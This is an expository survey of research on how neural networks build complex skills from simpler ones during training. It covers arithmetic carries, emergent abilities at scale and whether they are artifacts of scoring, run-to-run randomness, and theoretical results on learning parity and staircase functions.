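# How neural networks build complex capabilities from simpler skills during training

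## Skills, plateaus and what counts as an intermediate step

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, they tend to acquire simple skills before complex ones, and occasionally a complex skill appears quite suddenly after a long period of no apparent improvement. Sometimes the network builds the complex skill out of the simpler ones. In other cases, the simple skills come first only because they are easier, and the network would have learned the complex one just as soon without them. This difference matters in practice because a developer who knows that one skill enables another can teach the first skill early, hold it back, or watch for it as a sign that the second is coming.

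A skill is a kind of input-output behaviour that can be tested on its own, such as adding multi-digit numbers. A skill can have parts. To add 47 and 38, a schoolchild adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide addition in much the same way in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. "Base add" sums the two digits in a column, "make carry" determines whether the column passes a 1 to its neighbour, and "use carry" adds that 1 to the neighbour's sum. Multi-digit addition is a composite skill, and these smaller operations are its component skills.

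Arithmetic lessons divide addition into steps that start with the ones digit, but a network need not learn them in that order. In *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained to add four numbers at once mastered the highest digit of the answer first and the ones digit last.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Suppose the training material consists of lines such as "47+38=85". Given the characters so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next character. After "47+38=", it should assign nearly all of the probability to 8. The loss measures how far the network is from this. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct character, averaged over many examples.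 A network that assigns the same probability to all ten digits has a loss of ln 10 per digit, or about 2.3, while one that assigns 90% to the correct digit has a loss of about 0.1.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss, each training step makes the change

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss would rise with each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every parameter moves slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch of examples. Then a new batch comes in and the calculation starts again, for thousands or millions of steps.

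Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, with no reference to carrying or any other skill. It therefore doesn't move the network toward a mechanism that would lower the loss when complete but doesn't lower it at all when a quarter built. This is the main reason to suspect that intermediate steps matter. If a simpler skill lowers the loss by itself and brings the network close to the harder skill, gradient descent may reach the harder skill through the simpler one when it would not reach it directly. A stepping stone is an earlier skill or feature that makes a later one faster to learn, or learnable at all.

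For language models, the longest phase of training is usually pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and some publish them so that others can test what the network could do at each point. The Pythia models, a family released for this kind of research, have 154 checkpoints each. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these checkpoints are close together at the start (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and then 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Two skills that appear within the same 1,000-step interval therefore look simultaneous.

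Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer consists of layers, and each layer typically has several attention heads and a block of simple units often called an MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, while the network is producing the tens digit of 47 + 38, one head might copy the 4 and the 3, and another the 7 and the 8. The MLP then processes the information at that position. Later layers receive the output of earlier layers, so they can use a carry computed earlier. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation, such as detecting a carry.

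Progress is often uneven. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss or test score barely changes, and a phase change is the fast improvement that may follow it. A network can still be learning during a plateau. Suppose it adds each column perfectly but ignores carries. Two random digits sum to 10 or more in 45 cases out of 100, so all five columns of a five-digit sum stay below 10 only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If only complete answers are scored, the network therefore appears hardly able to add. Learning one more component, how to handle carries, raises its score to 100%. Real runs also contain partial solutions, though not always the ones a teacher would expect. In the four-digit addition runs of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the partial solution was the leading digit of the answer, which is the final carry.

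### Emergence over training time and over model scale

The word "emergence" can describe a difference between models of different sizes or a change in one model during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the first sense, which made the word popular. In this sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once model size or computing power passes some threshold. The evidence comes from comparing finished models of increasing size. In the second sense, an ability emerges when a single model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at a later one.

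A sudden change in ability between model sizes doesn't imply a sudden change during training, or vice versa. A large model might gradually learn to carry digits in addition over half its training while a small one never learns it. The finished models would then differ sharply, even though neither changed abruptly during training. The two are still connected. Baherwani and colleagues trace the same abilities through models of several sizes, each trained from ten random starting points, and find that larger models acquire them earlier on average, though the timing varies a good deal between runs of the same size. If training always stops at the same step, a skill that the large model learns halfway through and the small one would have learned just after the end looks like a skill that only large models can have.

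Stepping stones occur during training, so the comparison across model sizes gives only indirect evidence about them. It can show that large models have both column addition and carrying while small ones have only column addition, but not what either skill contributed to learning the other.

### Order, dependence and reuse

"The network learned to carry by building on column addition" can mean three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

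The claim about order, that column addition appeared first, can be tested using timing alone. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold. Comparing two emergence times shows which skill came first, within the spacing of the checkpoints. They built their composite tasks by chaining simpler ones, so the parts of each task are known. But they state explicitly that this structure is part of the task design and that they make no claim about what happens inside the model.

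Carrying depends on column addition if having learned column addition makes carrying faster to learn, or learnable at all. Watching one training run cannot establish this, because the claim is about what would have happened otherwise, so testing it requires changing the training. Researchers can teach column addition beforehand and see whether the network learns carrying sooner, or keep the network from learning column addition and see whether it still learns carrying. Both tests need a fair comparison. A network that practised column addition first has also had more training and become familiar with digits, plus signs and the layout of the problems. It should be compared with a network trained for the same number of steps on material that gives the same familiarity but doesn't teach column addition.

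Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, define skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a network trained on an even mixture of A and B needs no more total data to reach a set loss on B than a network trained on B alone. This test is demanding because half the examples in the mixture are not about B, but it is also lenient because a tie counts. It does not require A to come first. The results can differ from what the logic of the task suggests. In three-digit addition, practice on the tens digit helped networks learn the ones digit, even though calculating the ones digit requires nothing from the tens. Researchers therefore have to train networks to find out which skills help which, because they can't reliably infer this from the textbook method.

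It is harder to show that a simpler skill makes a complex one learnable at all than to show that it speeds up learning. An experiment can only show that the complex skill failed to appear within the training steps that researchers chose to run. A stronger claim requires a mathematical proof, and such proofs cover only simplified settings.

Reuse means that the trained network performs the finished skill with the same parts that perform the simpler one. For example, when it adds 47 and 38, the parts that produce the carry are the same ones that determine whether 7 + 8 reaches 10 when asked only that. Reuse describes the network after training, regardless of how it learned the skills. A common first step in testing for reuse is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read information such as the carry from the network's internal activity. But as Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A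 Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A powerful enough probe may even compute the carry itself from the digits.

Ablation comes closer to showing what particular parts of a network do. The experimenter disables those parts and checks which problems the network then gets wrong. If the parts handle carrying in addition, the network should fail on sums with carries but still solve sums without them.

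Removing part of any network is likely to do some damage, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares removing a circuit with removing a random set of parts of the same size and mix of types, and also measures the effect on other tasks. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own. An experimenter who tested only addition could therefore easily mistake parts that every task uses for parts that specifically carry digits.

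Any of the three claims can hold without the others. A network might first learn carries by rote for small numbers, use the resulting representation of digits to find a general method, and then stop using the rote answers. Carrying by rote would have been a stepping stone, but ablating it at the end of training would change nothing. A finished network might also reuse one carry detector for both tasks, even though the detector would have formed equally fast if the network had seen only complete sums. And a skill can come first without the later skill reusing any of its components. In the one-layer network of *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the use of carries lagged behind base addition during training, although the network had separate algorithms for the two.

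### Why order alone proves little

Qiu and colleagues saw a similar lag in their network and argued that base addition has to be accurate before the use of a carry can be. This is correct as arithmetic, since reliably getting the 8 in 85 requires being able to add 4 and 3 as well as the carried 1. But for the same reason, the lag would appear in almost any learner, including one in which no skill helped another.

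Suppose a composite task fails whenever any of its parts fails. Then every test item on which the whole comes out right is also an item on which each part came out right. Write c for accuracy on the whole and a₁, …, aₖ for accuracy on the parts, all measured on the same items. It follows that

c ≤ min(a₁, …, aₖ).

A composite skill c can never score higher than its weakest part, so if c has passed 80%, every part must have passed 80% at that checkpoint or an earlier one. This holds for any threshold, regardless of how the learner learns.

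There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 00 and 99. If every answer is written with three digits, so that 85 becomes 085, a lookup table of the answers has 30,000 cells. Suppose the table starts blank and the correct digits are filled in one at a time, in random order. When 80% of the cells are full, the table has about 80% of the ones digits, 80% of the tens digits and 80% of the hundreds digits, but only about 51% (0.8³) of the complete answers. Complete answers reach 80% when about 93% of the cells are full. Plotted against time, this looks just like a learner that masters single digits and then assembles them into sums, even though filling one cell never makes another easier to fill.

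Developmental psychologists had this argument long before language model researchers did. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) examined Jean Piaget's evidence that children's thinking passes through fixed stages. Much of that evidence consisted of abilities that always appear in the same order. Brainerd pointed out that in many of these sequences, which he called measurement sequences, the later ability consists of the earlier one plus something more. In his example, multiplication is repeated addition, so valid tests will find children who can do both, neither or only addition, but none who can only multiply. He argued that we need to explain why a child learns to multiply, but not why this happens after the child learns to add.

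More elaborate statistics on passes and failures do not necessarily help. Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, arranged the subskills of whole-number addition in their logical order, tested 111 schoolchildren, and calculated a standard measure of transfer from each level to the next. The measure supported the logical order, but it also supported a random order of the same items.

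Practice adds a further bias in the same direction. Every column of every sum gives practice in adding two digits, but only 45% of columns of random digits produce a carry by themselves. Carries that pass through several columns are rarer still. In 445 + 555, for example, the 1 carried from the ones column brings the tens column to 10, and the carry from the tens does the same to the hundreds. For a carry from the ones column to pass through the tens, the ones digits must sum to at least 10 and the tens digits to exactly 9, which happens in 4.5% of random sums. A network may well learn such cases last simply because they are so rare in its training data.

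The inequality assumes the same fixed threshold for the composite and its components. If "learned" means reaching half of the network's own best score, a composite that peaks at 20% counts as learned at 10%, possibly well before a component that peaks at 100% reaches 50%. The inequality can also fail when the network guesses correctly by chance, as half of guesses on a yes-or-no question are, or when a component's test requires something extra, such as handling an unfamiliar phrasing of the question. Liu and colleagues found that composites sometimes come out ahead of their components in language models.

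If a learner passes a test of a composite task before a test of one of its supposed parts, Brainerd would blame a faulty test. A neural network might instead be doing the composite task without using that part. A child who has memorised the times tables can multiply single digits without adding, and a network can memorise far more. If the reversal still appears with better tests, it is more informative than the expected order, because it is evidence that the network didn't have to master the part first. The network may still have depended on the part to some degree. For example, a network that gets carries right 40% of the time would fail a 50% threshold, but that partial skill may already be helping it learn to add.

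## Jumps in benchmark scores as models grow

The best-known evidence that abilities can appear abruptly comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. When researchers gave the same benchmark to language models of increasing size, some scores stayed at the level of guessing across several sizes and then rose sharply. This may be because the task needs several skills and only the large models have all of them. But a jump can also come from the way the benchmark awards points, or from luck in training.

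### The jumps reported in 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) looked for abilities that emerge with model size, identifying them by scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. Their main examples were eight tasks given to five families of models, with at most a few solved examples shown first. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

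Two researchers sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors, by the shape of their curves of score against model size. They labelled 25 tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 with PaLM, a later Google family with up to 540 billion parameters. Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, added 51 MMLU subjects and some single tasks and prompting methods. He also asked whether models were learning "compositional abilities" that let them solve harder problems, but the list is not evidence either way, because it records only which models passed which tests.

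The curves of score against model size have few points. The Gopher family, for example, had models with 0.4, 1.4, 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, and its MMLU scores rose only between the last two. A score that climbed steadily over this 40-fold gap would look the same as one that jumped at 100 billion. Size also wasn't the only factor. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, more than twice as big, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

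### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
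| 0.80 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 60 |

Each row raises p by 0.15, but the score rises by about 1 point, then 9, then 49. On a test of 100 problems, a model that gets half its steps right has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so its score will probably match that of a model that can't do any of the steps.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the published jumps arose in this way. They supposed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting an answer of k tokens entirely right is about

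e^(−k(N/c)^α).

For large k, this curve stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew when they counted only exactly correct answers, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer. They then generated more test problems to measure very low scores, and found that even the small models got more answers exactly right than they would by chance.

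Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the BIG-Bench results. Of 39 scoring methods, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the tasks that Wei had labelled emergent used one of two methods: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 point if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other BIG-Bench tasks used the same two methods. As a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, this ability seemed to appear suddenly.

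### What scoring leaves unexplained

The ten-step example shows that the final score can jump when accuracy on each step improves gradually, but not that step accuracy does improve gradually. If p went from 0.5 to 0.95 between two neighbouring model sizes, the final score would also jump, and only a separate test of the steps could distinguish the two cases. Wei and colleagues had already objected that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why the intermediate steps become better than random. The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets all ten steps right in 80% of problems and none in the rest also has p = 0.8, but it scores 80% rather than the 11% given by the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors aren't independent and used the formula as an approximation.

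Jumps on multiple-choice exams need a different explanation, since the answer is often a single letter. A small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but if this happened at a different model size for each question, the average score would rise gradually. A jump in the average means that many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

Some jumps also appear under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2,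 then began to improve. For the two exams, the probability the models gave the correct option had the same turning point. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports jumps under continuous measures on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a continuous measure, the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. In Du and colleagues' runs, the Brier score on the two exams improved before the turning point but was still no better than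 0.75. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct option fell steadily with size, but so did its loss on the wrong options, until the two diverged and accuracy rose. Some of the smooth curves may therefore reflect more cautious guessing, with models learning to tell right answers from wrong ones only later.

### Theories of scale and combined skills

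If larger models can combine more skills, should we expect their scores to jump? Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, concluded that the improvement should be gradual. They didn't analyse training itself. They started from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's loss to its size and its training data. For the Chinchilla models, the formula is

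L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 comes from the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, and making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves it.

Arora and Goyal divide text into short pieces and suppose that understanding each piece takes k skills, such as working out whom "they" refers to or knowing what a permit is. Their key assumption is that these skills combine at random. They also assume that a model's errors on comprehension questions closely follow its excess loss. They then prove that a low overall error rate guarantees a low error rate on most skills, regardless of which pieces the model gets wrong.

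To extend this to combinations of skills, they join the pieces into random pairs. A model that fails on 10% of single pieces fails on at least one piece in at most 20% of the pairs. If a tenfold increase in scale halves its error rate to 5%, at most 10% of the pairs contain a failure. Each pair of pieces uses 2k random skills, which can be grouped into k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that held for single skills at the old size therefore holds for pairs of skills at the new size, and another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four. Ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion sets of four, too many for the training text to include them all, so the model must handle combinations it has never seen.

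Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence". Their result depends heavily on skills being mixed at random, but in real text, calculus nearly always appears with algebra and seldom with Persian proverbs. They allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and news, but then they can't predict how fast the model improves on each. They also measure a skill only by success on pieces of text that require it together with other skills, so the theory doesn't distinguish a model that built one skill out of another from one that learned the two separately.

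*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a mathematical model that produces jumps because skills have prerequisites. In the model, a network learns small units called concepts from text, and larger networks can hold more of them. Skills are arranged in levels, and a network acquires a skill when it has learned a related concept and all the skill's prerequisites on the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked if their concepts appear together often enough and the network has the prerequisites for both. Links also form chains, so a network that can combine A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C.

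While links are rare, the skills form many small, separate groups. Once each skill has more than one link on average, a single large group appears and quickly absorbs most of the others. If d is the average number of links per skill, the share γ of skills in the large group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ).

This share, γ, is zero up to d = 1, then 58% at d = 1.5, 80% at d = 2 and 94% at d = 3. A task that needs five skills is sure to succeed if all five are in the group, which has probability γ⁵, or about 7%, 32% and 74% at those three values of d. Multiplying probabilities makes the rise steeper, as in the ten-step example, but there is also a real threshold at d = 1, below which the large group doesn't exist.

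Higher levels pass their thresholds at larger model sizes because their links require skills from lower levels. In one of Nayak and Varshney's calculations, a benchmark draws on skills around levels 20, 60 and 95 out of 100. Accuracy rises at several model sizes, with plateaus in between, so a score that has stopped improving may rise again in larger models. The theory leaves out training time, so it doesn't predict plateaus during training. It also assumes that skills have prerequisites, so it can show how prerequisites would affect benchmark curves but can't provide evidence that they exist.

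### Luck between training runs

Models of the same size can also perform differently, because the random seed for each training run sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Published scaling curves usually have one run per size, so they don't show this variation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

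Suppose the chance of success is 30% at the smallest of three model sizes, 50% at the middle size and 70% at the largest. Researchers who train one model of each size have a 24.5% chance of seeing a jump at the middle size and the same chance of seeing one at the largest. They have a 15% chance of seeing the middle model succeed and the largest fail.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. No network succeeded with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most runs at this minimum size also failed, so someone who trained only one network per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

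Because repeating the full training of a large model hundreds of times would be very expensive, Zhao and colleagues took models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When practice questions made up 10% of the material, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that hardly ever gave a valid answer and a group that scored at chance or better. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. But these models had learned the material before the reset, so the experiment shows how models recover an ability, which may differ from how they first acquire it.

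An MMLU question requires both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps to the format, so the second ability may be the missing component. A small model could then know many of the answers and still score at chance. The format may not explain every case, however. Du and colleagues found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, while staying at chance on MMLU. They suspected that MMLU was harder.

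### From finished models to a single training run

Plotting scores against loss lets researchers compare finished models with models still in training. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that all three followed the same curve. At a given loss, a large model partway through training scored about as well as a smaller one that had trained for longer. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports the same for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On a small artificial task, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that networks of different sizes improved abruptly at nearly the same loss, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples to reach it. These results fit the earlier point that a small model may lack an ability only because its training ended too soon.

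Benchmark scores can still be hard to predict from a model's loss. If a model scores at chance with a loss of 2.3, that score doesn't show that improvement will start at 2.2. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, were too noisy, had no trend or rose suddenly. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another, which differed in architecture, question format and number of answer choices. The relationship between loss and scores also depends on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and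 architecture, provided that they learned from the same data.

An ability that improves sharply on a plot against loss can still develop slowly during training. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the training text from one trillion to two trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.03. An ability that develops while the loss falls from 2.20 to 2.17 could therefore take half of a long training run to develop. The usual plots against model size make it even harder to see how long an ability took to develop, because one step along the axis often means ten times as many parameters.

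The loss can't be used to identify the skills involved either, because it is an average over all kinds of text. Du and colleagues' models began to solve exam questions and mathematics problems at about the same loss. Both tasks may have needed a common component skill, or the models may have learned several unrelated skills at similar times. Finding one of the suspected components in a smaller, fully trained model wouldn't settle this, because that model is a separate network with its own random start rather than an earlier stage of the larger one. The larger model may have learned to answer the exam questions before it learned that component, or without it.

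## Proofs about functions that are easy to learn only in stages

For some artificial functions, unlike for benchmark tasks, mathematicians can work out whether learning a simpler part makes the whole faster to learn. They calculate how many training steps gradient descent needs to learn a function, then add simpler parts to it and calculate again. Much of this work starts from parity, a function with no useful simpler parts.

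### Why parity is hard

The parity of a group of bits is odd if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. In the parity learning problem, each example is a string of d random bits, labelled with the parity of k of them. The positions of these k bits are the same in every example, but the learner doesn't know them. With d = 100 and k = 4, there are 3,921,225 possible sets of positions.

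Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one, and a computer could find it by checking every set. Parity is hard for gradient descent because a nearly correct set predicts the answer no better than chance. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 17, 42 and 80. A network that has found the first three is still right only half the time, because bit 80 is as likely to be 1 as 0, and a 1 flips the answer. No smaller group of the bits helps predict the answer either, so a partial skill doesn't lower the loss. By contrast, a network learning to add numbers gets some sums right even if it ignores carries.

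Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that any algorithm that learns this function only from noisy averages over the examples needs on the order of d^k such averages. Gradient descent is roughly this type of algorithm, since each gradient is an average. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the hidden positions quickly, but only if the labels contain no errors.

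### From the size of the signal to the learning time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, work out how long gradient descent takes when each step uses one new random example. In a simplified version of their calculation, we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so the parity of four bits is their product, z₁z₂z₃z₄. We consider a single unit of the network, whose output is a smooth function of the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and start every weight at 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d = 100.

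The average push on w₁ is the average of the label times x₁ times the slope of the unit's function. Multiplying the label by x₁ leaves z₂z₃z₄, because z₁ times itself is 1. Averaging over random bits then cancels everything in the slope except the part proportional to z₂z₃z₄, whose size is about w₂w₃w₄. The average push on a relevant weight is therefore about d^(−3/2), or 0.001. For an irrelevant input, the label times the input is a product of five bits, and the average push is about d^(−5/2), or 0.00001. The average push is thus larger on the relevant weights, but a single example pushes each weight in a random direction by an amount of order 1, which is far larger than either average.

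Let α be the common size of the four relevant weights and η the step size. Each step adds about ηα³ to α, so 1/α² falls by about 2η per step. It starts at d, and α becomes large after T steps, where

ηT ≈ d/2.

Meanwhile the random pushes accumulate to about η√T. This has to stay below the starting weight of 1/√d, or the noise would overwhelm the signal. Ignoring constants, η is d/T, so the condition becomes d/√T < 1/√d, or

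T > d³.

With 100 inputs, that is about a million steps. The same calculation for k hidden bits gives about d^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2. For a single hidden bit, the push has a constant size, and the noise condition gives about d steps.

### Staircases and the leap

Now suppose that the label is a sum of four terms,

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Functions of this shape are called staircases. The last term is the same parity as before, and at the start its push on w₄ is just as weak, about w₁w₂w₃ = 0.001. But the first term pushes w₁ with a constant force, so w₁ becomes large within about d steps. This raises the second term's push on w₂, which is proportional to w₁, from 0.1 to about 1. Once w₂ is large, the third term makes w₃ large in the same way. By then the push on w₄ is about a thousand times stronger than at the start, so w₄ is easy to learn too. Each stage takes about d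 steps, so the whole function takes a few hundred steps instead of a million.

The leap measures how far a function is from such a staircase. Write the function as a sum of products and arrange the products in some order. For each one, count the variables that haven't appeared in any earlier product, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that this largest count can take under any order. If S₁, …, S_m are the sets of variables in the products, then

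Leap = min over orders π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1))|.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with d inputs and leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1. The table applies this estimate to several functions with 100 inputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Function | New variables per term, in the best order | Leap | Steps |
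|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅ | 1, 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding only z₁z₂ to the parity of four bits lowers the leap to 2 and removes most of the difficulty. For the function in the last row, a network would learn z₁ long before z₂z₃z₄z₅, but z₁ does not strengthen the signal for the larger term because the two share no variables. A record of when the network learned each term would look much like the record for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, where the early term cuts the learning time a hundredfold.

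The benefit also depends on the learner. A linear method, which combines a fixed set of features, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn any four-variable product in the table, regardless of which simpler terms accompany it. Simpler terms help a neural network because learning them changes the weights that the harder terms depend on.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth and almost all functions that depend on a fixed number of variables, with either random bits or Gaussian inputs (numbers drawn from a bell curve). The proofs in the 2023 paper are much narrower and assume Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network. Training adjusts the first layer and then the second, with an added operation that stops the first-layer weights from growing too large. The functions are nested, like z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and each term must introduce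 at least two new variables.

This function and z₁z₂z₃z₄ both meet the conditions. The proofs give training times of about d for this function and d³ for z₁z₂z₃z₄, up to logarithmic factors. Abbe and colleagues also prove that if training on z₁z₂z₃z₄ stops much earlier than d³, the first-layer weights have barely moved.

The full staircase adds one variable at a time, so these proofs don't cover it, but an earlier result does. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied two-layer networks with random bits as inputs, in a mathematical limit that describes very wide networks. They proved that a network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's leap is 1, and that it can learn almost all leap-1 functions from that many. One exception is z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃. The three variables play identical roles, so their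 weights grow together and the network takes much longer to tell them apart. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem.

Experiments that train both layers at once, as is usual, support the wider conjecture. In one experiment from the 2023 paper, the input was 100 random bits and the function had four terms containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each including all the variables of the previous term. The error fell in separate drops, after stretches of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, which matches the prediction for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Abbe and colleagues call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

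A staircase is a different task from parity because its label contains the simpler terms, so a network lowers its loss as soon as it learns them. If the label contained only the final product, learning z₁ or z₁z₂ along the way would not lower the loss. Similarly, complex functions failed to evolve in digital organisms when experimenters rewarded only the final function.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

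Networks do eventually learn plain parity, and the way they learn it makes plateaus harder to interpret. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable step size, every kind solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In nearly all cases, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

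The network seems to make gradual progress during the plateau rather than search at random until it gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Learning times also depended mainly on the network's initial weights, and hardly on which examples it saw. Widening the network eventually stopped speeding up learning, although a wider network should be able to try more guesses in parallel. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew steadily throughout the plateau.

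The calculation for four hidden bits shows how weights can grow steadily while the unit's response to the product of those bits stays small. Since 1/α² falls at a constant rate, the relevant weights take about three quarters of the training time to double from 0.1 to 0.2, and they reach 0.5 after 97% of it. The response is proportional to α⁴, so at that point it is only about 6% of its final size. Barak and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified network that multiplies several weighted sums together. With at least three hidden bits, the share of training time during which the error is 49% or more approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

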